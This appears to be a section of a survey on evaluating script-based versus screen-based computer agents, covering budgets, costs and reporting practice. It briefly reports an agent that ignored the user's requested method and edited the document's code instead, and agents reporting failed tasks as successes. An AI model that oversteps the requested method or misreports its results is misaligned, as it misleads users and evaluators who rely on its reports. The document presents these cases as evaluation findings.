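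The average cost of $2.37 also pays for a script that can be reused. The agent can turn the script into a command that takes inputs such as a city and a date, so later runs need little or no work from a model. If a script ran 50 times, the original cost would come to about five cents per run. The script can only be reused while the website stays the same, and Lu and colleagues expect real maintenance costs from testing old scripts and replacing broken ones.

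GPT-5.4 solved 60.1% of the long web tasks in Odysseys with Webwright and 33.5% as a screen agent. Both setups had 100 steps, but a script can visit several pages in one step. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 32 points on these tasks when it got 200 steps, so part of Webwright's advantage probably comes from the step limit.

### A form with twelve fields

Suppose an agent has to fill in a form with nine text boxes and three drop-down menus. A screen agent that takes one action per step needs 18 steps to click each box and type into it, and six more to open each menu and pick an entry. Submitting the form and reporting take one step each, which brings the total to 26.

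A script agent could do the same work in four steps. First it prints a list of the fields, then it runs a script that fills in all twelve, submits the form and saves a screenshot. In the third step it looks at the screenshot, and in the fourth it reports. With a limit of 20 steps, only the script agent could finish.

Batched actions would also shorten the screen agent's run. But a script, unlike a fixed list of clicks, can wait for a menu to load, read back what it typed and stop if the value is wrong.

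The drawback, as with a batch, is that the model gets no feedback while the script runs. Suppose the website clears the postal code whenever the country changes, and the script enters the postal code first. Every command runs without an error, the site rejects the form, and the script prints "submitted". A screen agent would have a good chance of noticing the empty box in its next screenshot. The script agent finds out only if it inspects the result, and then it has to work out which action caused the problem. A check after every field would catch the error sooner, but the agent has to include it in the script.

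Running a script again can also do harm. Repeating a flight search only takes more time, but if a script orders a laptop and then fails while reading the confirmation, a second run may order another one. Webwright's final run in an empty folder carries the same risk on tasks that change something.

Lu and colleagues expect agents to use scripts for common, well-structured work and to click when a page is unfamiliar or unstable. One WeaveBench run shows why an agent may need both. The agent had to complete a four-part insurance form that required a name in Chinese characters and included a sliding puzzle to block bots. Its normal typing tool dropped the characters, so it entered them with a shell command. It then solved the puzzle by dragging the piece with the pointer.

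### CUAWright on OSWorld 2.0

*CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), released in October by a team with the same lead author, extends this approach to the whole desktop. The agent's only tool is a terminal. The agent normally reads text, but it can run a command to take a screenshot, move the pointer or press a key.

On Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5.4 solved 88.1% of the tasks with CUAWright, compared with 83.4% for the screen agent that Lu and colleagues use as a baseline. Webwright solved 86.7%, so it beat a good screen agent by only about ten tasks. On Odysseys, CUAWright reached 77.5% with the same model.

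Lu and colleagues used 105 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, with a limit of 300 steps, and compared their results with published ones.

| Model and scaffold | Partial score | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, published | 47.5% | 13.9% | $16.1 |
| GPT-5.5, CUAWright | 63.2% | 25.7% | $10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, published | 62.7% | 27.3% | $13.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, CUAWright | 67.9% | 27.6% | $4.4 |
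| GPT-5.6 Sol, CUAWright without direct file changes | 55.5% | 15.5% | $4.9 |

GPT-5.5 completed almost twice as many tasks with CUAWright. GPT-5.6 Sol completed about the same number but cost two thirds less. A price cut accounts for a small part of that saving, since the runs would have cost $5.7 per task at the old price.

The agents often wrote small tools for themselves. In one run, the agent had to find and fix the cause of an unusually high cloud-computing bill. It wrote a 37-line program that finds a button by name and clicks it, then used the program 15 more times. It completed the task in 69 steps without taking a screenshot.

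Lu and colleagues also divided GPT-5.6 Sol's runs by method. The agent completed the task in 10 of the 30 runs (33.3%) where it never used the pointer or keyboard commands, and in 19 of the 75 runs (25.3%) where it used them at least once. The researchers call the terminal-only results significantly better, but the 8-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 10 points.

Even a larger gap wouldn't show that using only the terminal caused it, because the agent chose its method on each task. That choice depends partly on the task, since dragging puzzle pieces requires a pointer and installing software doesn't. The agent may also turn to the pointer after its scripts have failed, in which case the task's difficulty led to the mixed method.

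The same totals could arise even if the method had no effect. Suppose the agent completes 40% of the easier tasks and 20% of the harder ones, whichever method it uses.

| | Terminal only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks completed | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Harder tasks completed | 2 of 10 | 11 of 55 |
| All tasks completed | 10 of 30 | 19 of 75 |

The terminal-only runs look better here only because they include a larger share of easier tasks.

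The labels are also imprecise. A run counts as terminal-only even if the agent clicks buttons through the browser's programming interface, as in the billing task, and as mixed even if the agent used a pointer command only to bring a window to the front.

Researchers have to assign the agent a method, programs or clicks, to measure the method's effect. Lu and colleagues did something like this when they told GPT-5.6 Sol not to change files directly, and it completed about 13 fewer tasks. But the rule also stopped the agent from saving notes and building tools, so we can't attribute the loss to clicking alone.

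Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Universe*, made a cleaner comparison by giving agents the same 244 OSWorld tasks twice, with a limit of 60 steps, once with the screen only and once with prepared commands as well. The commands raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 66.8% to 68.0%, a gain of three tasks. Three other models that Shi and colleagues hadn't trained for the purpose, Kimi K2.5, Seed2.1 Pro and EvoCUA-8B, gained two to eight tasks. Offering commands alone therefore added little, as did telling GPT-4o to prefer the terminal on DSAgentBench. A small model that Shi and colleagues trained to combine the two interfaces gained 41 tasks.

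On tasks that GPT-5.5 solved both with commands and with the screen alone, the screen-only runs took on average 1.55 times as many steps. Across all tasks, however, it averaged more steps with commands (19.0) than without them (14.7), probably because some unsuccessful runs became longer. The comparison leaves out operating-system tasks and tasks that involve several applications, so the benefit of commands might be larger on the full benchmark.

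### Whether a shell is fair on a screen task

One argument for letting the agent choose its method in an evaluation is that someone who wants the blank cells in a spreadsheet filled rarely cares whether the agent clicks or writes Python. Yang, Fan and Huang go further and argue that commands should be the default for many agent tasks, with the screen as a fallback. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, accepts methods that its task writers didn't expect. It had marked one task, changing the background of VS Code, as impossible until agents did it with an extension.

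A free-choice score measures how much of this work an agent can do on a computer with all the usual tools. It poorly predicts how the agent would do on a remote desktop or an old business program that it can reach only through the screen.

Restricting agents to the screen tests how well they can use it. Zhou and colleagues ruled out programming to measure the effect of the interface separately from general coding ability. Their test therefore fails agents on tasks that they might finish with a short script, so it can understate how useful an agent would be at work. Neither allowing programs nor forbidding them is unfair in itself, but it is a mistake to treat a score from a test that allows both programs and clicks as evidence of screen skill, or a screen-only score as an estimate of how much work an agent could do.

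It helps if evaluators report what the agent did, so that readers don't mistake its score for a measure of clicking. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), the agent solved 79.5% of OSWorld-Verified, and 40.7% of its actions there were commands. On OSWorld 2.0, commands made up 55.1% of its actions.

Another approach is to build tasks that agents can't shortcut. *Learn from Move* (2026) questions the value of making screen tasks ever longer when other interfaces can simplify them, and proposes tasks in which the agent must discover hidden rules by interacting with the screen. WeaveBench's 114 tasks require both screen work and commands, and no model passed more than 3.5% of them with only one of the two. That figure overstates the need for commands, since many screen-only runs failed when the screenshots overflowed the model's context.

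It is hard to design tasks that make agents combine the screen with commands. Shi and colleagues also built 160 tasks for this purpose, but GPT-5.5 used commands for every recorded action on them and still scored higher than the other five models tested.

When the user specifies a method, the agent is no longer free to choose another. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a WeaveBench task in which the agent had to apply heading styles through LibreOffice's menus. The agent edited the document's underlying code instead and scored zero, although the headings looked right. The zero is defensible because the agent ignored part of the request. If the instruction had asked only for correct headings, the same edit should have passed as long as the styles were right.

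## Choosing a common budget for agents of different design

Evaluators comparing a browser agent with a shell agent have to decide how much work each may do. They can give both agents the same limit, set each agent's limit high enough that raising it would not change its score, or publish success rates across a range of limits and let readers choose one. Each option has a good argument for it, and the choice can determine which agent scores higher.

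### The same limit for every agent

Without a common limit, a developer can raise an agent's score by paying for more attempts. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, give the example of AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022. It solved almost no problems with one attempt at each, over 15% of them with a thousand attempts and over 30% with a million. They argue that evaluations should control for cost even if researchers care only about good design, because retrying raises accuracy without improving the design.

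AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens on its cybersecurity tasks because it can't calculate an 80% time horizon unless models fail some of the long tasks. Without the limit, the newest models fail too few. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the trend would mean little if the later models had also received more tokens.

The low limit is a reasonable way to continue an old series of measurements, but it is a poor basis for saying what a model can't do, because it produces failures that come from a shortage of tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and its failures on the sixth disappeared when AISI removed the limit. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six within the limit, so even a limit of 2.5 million tokens no longer produces the failures that the method relies on. Longer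 tasks would be a better remedy, and AISI is building harder tests.

The same limit can also affect agents differently. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allowances of computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with unlimited resources than with strict enforcement of the benchmark's specifications. Up to about three times the specified resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4, because the agent could use methods that the tighter limits had ruled out.

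On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory. A tight memory limit favors the latter approach, and a tight step limit similarly favors agents that act immediately over agents that explore their environment first.

*From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) describes a benchmark for software agents that gives every agent the same number of main requests to the model but lets each keep its own tools and its own way of managing the conversation. The benchmark counts requests, not shell commands, so an agent that packs five commands into one request uses only one request from its budget.

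### A limit that stops few runs

The best reason for a high limit is to avoid concluding that an agent can't do a task when it only ran out of budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* makes this argument for safety and policy, where the mistake is most serious. A model that fails to complete a cyberattack within 2.5 million tokens may still succeed for an attacker who can pay for 50 million.

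No single token budget is high enough for every benchmark. In AISI's runs with feedback, a budget of 10 million tokens accounted for 39% of the failures on TerminalBench, while a budget of 30 million accounted for only about 1% of those on SWE-Bench Pro.

AISI's paper includes a simple measure that can help an evaluator judge whether a limit L is high enough. It compares the success rate at the limit with the rate at half the limit:

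g = [S(L) − S(L/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

The result, g, is the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase in the budget, at the pace of the last doubling. AISI calls the remaining growth weak if g is below 1. For browser agent A from the earlier example, the success rate is 30% at 25 steps and 80% at 50, so g is about 166 and the curve is still climbing steeply. For shell agent B, the rate is 60% at both points, so g is zero. By this measure, 50 steps is enough for B but not for A. The measure isn't sufficient alone, because a curve can flatten and rise again, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 on Odysseys. The evaluator should also check that the limit stopped few runs.

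Agents that get stuck in loops will never pass that check. Separate limits also hide a difference in effort. If agent A gets 200 steps and agent B gets 50, a reader who sees only their scores can't tell that A may have taken four times as many steps.

### The whole curve and its price

Publishing the curve of performance against budget avoids having to choose one limit for every agent. AISI points out that the high end of the curve shows what a well-funded user could achieve, and the low end shows what someone with little money could.

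Testing at a single step limit can hide large differences in how agents respond to more steps, as results on the 3D benchmark SceneActBench show. Zhao and colleagues scored saved checkpoints at limits from 10 to 150 steps. From the lowest limit to the highest, overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, depending on the agent, and the agents' ranking changed. On the task of finding a camera's position, one agent gained 15.7 points and another 79.2. On the task with moving parts, the change ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 6.1.

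The drawback of a higher limit is that the extra tokens go only to runs that had not finished at the lower one, which have the longest histories and are often the least likely to succeed. On SWE-Bench Pro, AISI allowed up to 14 million extra tokens per run, and the score rose by 0.3 points.

Agent evaluations are expensive even without long tails. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, and could afford only one run per task for most combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of a web benchmark because they expected running it to cost about $20,000. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an independent reproduction cost $46,000 for 242 evaluations, or about $190 each.

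With a fixed amount of money, longer runs leave less for additional tasks and repetitions. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) examines how to decide between two agents after running only part of a benchmark. It warns that an evaluator can save money and still look at the wrong groups of tasks. This is a particular risk when comparing interfaces, because the cheapest tasks are usually short, and a step limit hardly affects them.

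For most comparisons, the most efficient approach is probably to do one set of runs with a generous limit, without telling the agents what it is. The evaluator can then publish the curve of success rate against budget used and read off the result at any common limit up to that one. Agents that plan around a stated limit still need new runs at each limit.

### Steps, dollars, tokens and minutes

To give two agents the same limit, an evaluator first has to choose a unit, such as steps, dollars or tokens. Suppose each step costs $0.10 for browser agent A and $0.02 for shell agent B. These flat prices are a simplification, since later steps usually cost more. The token limits in the table assume that each step adds 5,000 tokens to A's history and 1,000 to B's, and that tokens are counted again each time the agent rereads them.

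| Limit per task | Steps for A | Steps for B | Solved by A | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 8 | 6 |
| $0.60 | 6 | 30 | 0 | 6 |
| $5 | 50 | 250 | 8 | 6 or 7 |
| 500,000 tokens | 13 | 31 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 million tokens | 44 | 99 | 7 | 6 or 7 |

A solves 8 tasks to B's 6 when each agent gets 50 steps, but none to B's 6 when each gets $0.60. B leads at every dollar limit below $3.50, the point at which A solves its sixth task and ties. At $5, B could take 250 steps, but its recorded runs stop at 50, so we don't know whether it would have solved the one task still open.

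Including failures, the 50-step runs cost $33.10 for A and $2.32 for B, or $4.14 and $0.39 per solved task. A solved two more tasks than B for an extra $30.78, or $15.39 per additional task, which is much more than its average. Whether that is worth paying depends on the value of a closed ticket.

Dollars are the right unit for a buyer, but when prices change, an agent's score under a dollar limit can change even if the agent and the tasks stay the same. Kapoor and colleagues note in their leaderboard paper that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. If A's price fell that much, to $0.02 per step, a limit of $1 per task would allow 50 steps instead of ten, and A would solve eight tasks instead of none.

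Ignoring caching can also make cost figures wrong. For one of its coding scaffolds, the leaderboard calculated costs at full price for all input, including text that the provider had served from its cache at a discount. In the earlier example of a 40-step browser run, ignoring the cache would make the input look nine times as expensive as it was.

A benchmark can also distort costs by using a system differently from how people normally do. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues give the example of NovelQA, which loads a whole novel into a model and asks all the questions at once. A system that looks up only the relevant passages costs half as much on this test. But readers normally ask one question at a time, so a model that reads the whole novel has to process it again for each question. Looking up passages then costs less than a twentieth as much.

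Kapoor and colleagues recommend measuring cost in dollars when choosing a product, but not for scientific comparisons of models. They also ask evaluators to publish input and output token counts so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

Token counts don't change when prices do, but tokens from different models aren't equivalent. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. When Kapoor and colleagues plotted accuracy against tokens on their leaderboard, Opus was among the best choices on three of eight benchmarks, but on only one when they plotted accuracy against dollars. Providers also count tokens differently, and a total that counts cached tokens the same as new ones makes an agent with a long history look more expensive than it is.

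Clock time matters to a user who is waiting, but it also depends on how busy the servers are. Suppose agent A gets ten minutes per task. If each step takes 12 seconds, it can take 50 steps and solves eight tasks. If a busy provider slows each step to 15 seconds, it can take only 40 steps and solves six. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably for this reason, but hasn't measured the effect. Kapoor and colleagues did not rely on the times from their leaderboard runs because they ran hundreds of tasks in parallel, as running them one after another would have taken weeks. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting median and 95th-percentile times together with the hardware and the software that served the model.

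### Cost and limits on existing leaderboards

*AI Agents That Matter* helped establish the practice of plotting accuracy against cost. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reran three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They compared the agents with simple alternatives, such as calling the model up to five times until its code passed the example tests. One alternative, which made the model's output slightly more random with each retry, was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more than this alternative, and the third cost over 50 times more.

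On such a plot, the agents worth considering lie on the Pareto frontier, where no other agent is both cheaper and more accurate. Escalation, another of the simple alternatives, starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones when the tests fail. If agents A and B were combined this way, with B trying all ten tasks and A then trying the four that B failed, they would solve nine for $18.12, or $2.01 per solved task. That is more tasks than A solves alone, for little more than half the cost. But this works only if something detects B's failures, and three of the four were wrong finishes that B reported as successes.

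In 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard plotted accuracy against cost for nine models on nine benchmarks. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, GPT-5 in one scaffold solved 42.3% of the 300 tasks for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in another solved 40.0% for $1,577. Each solved task therefore cost about $1.35 with GPT-5 and $13.14 with Claude Sonnet 4. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, o3 with tools scored 9.2% for $111.11, and o4-mini without tools got the same score for $1.74.

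The leaderboard is now useful mainly as a record and a method. Princeton University's *HAL* site, which hosts it, lists 26,597 runs as of November 2026, but the team has paused adding new models and is working on measures of reliability. The top entries are models from 2025. The team has declared one benchmark, CORE-Bench, solved. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% on it in Claude Code, and 95.5% after people corrected the grading, far more than it scored in the leaderboard's own scaffold. The site's front page shows each agent's score and cost, but not its limit or how many of its runs the limit stopped.

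Yutori's August 2026 copy of the OSWorld-Verified results table has columns for the maximum number of steps, the number of runs, whether the agent had a tool for running code, and whether it made several attempts at each task. It has no columns for tokens, dollars or stopped runs.

These columns explain some large differences in score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% at 15 steps, 58.1% at 50 and 62.9% at 100. Agent S3 with GPT-5 scored 62.6% with one attempt per task and 69.9% when it chose the best of ten. The table gives a maximum of 100 steps for both, although ten attempts could take up to 1,000 steps in total. GBOX Agent scored 64.2% with a limit of 15 steps. It may be very efficient or may count steps differently, and the table doesn't show which.

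Most entries come from a single run, so their variation is unknown, but the table lists their standard deviation as 0.0, which could easily be mistaken for perfect consistency. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% at 50 steps and 41.4% at 100, a drop of about nine tasks that may well be due to chance.

Even the number of tasks can vary, because *OSWorld* allows evaluators to leave out eight that need Google Drive. An agent that solves 300 tasks would score 81.3% on the full set of 369 and 83.1% on the reduced set of 361. The maintainers ask evaluators to state which number they used, but Yutori's table has no column for it.

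### What to report

There is still little official guidance on these choices. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026 and acknowledged that consistent practices were only starting to develop. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, left agent evaluations out of its best-practice document and referred readers to the NIST draft and other sources.

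Small leads need particular care. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

Comparing two agents task by task shows how much evidence supports a lead. With 50 steps, A and B both solve five tasks and both fail one. A alone solves three and B alone solves one, so A's lead of 8 to 6 depends on four tasks. If the agents were equally good, a split of those four tasks at least as uneven as three to one would occur five times in eight.

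A report that compares agents of different design should include at least the following:

- The unit and the limit, since A and B change places when the unit changes from steps to dollars. The report should also mention any overshoot. *GateTruth* (2026), a benchmark for chip-design agents, checks its limits only between operations, so one long command can exceed them.
- The share of runs that the limit stopped, because it shows how many failures a higher limit might have prevented. These runs belong in the total, while runs that an outage interrupted need a separate count. The report should also state whether a stopped run can pass. In *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks*, a correct repair still counts after the requests run out, whereas *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) requires agents to stay within the budget.
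- Whether the agent knew its limit and its costs, because an agent can't economize on a cost it doesn't see. *EcoAgent-Bench* therefore draws no conclusions about economical choices from runs in which the prices were hidden.
- The actions the agent could take, and how many fit in one step, because a limit of 500 steps can allow 500 clicks or more than 2,000, and a screen agent with a code tool may hardly need the screen.
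- The tasks that are impossible through one of the interfaces, with scores both including and excluding them, because removing such tasks more than doubled the command agent's lead in one of the phone comparisons.
- The uncertainty of the difference between agents, calculated task by task and preferably from several runs, because two separate scores don't show how few tasks may lie behind a lead.
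- The total cost divided by the number of solved tasks, with failed runs included and token counts alongside, because an average over successes hides the money spent on failures and a dollar figure goes out of date. The success rate has to stand next to it. In *GateTruth*, Llama 4 Maverick cost almost nothing and met none of its eight objectives, probably because it gave up early.
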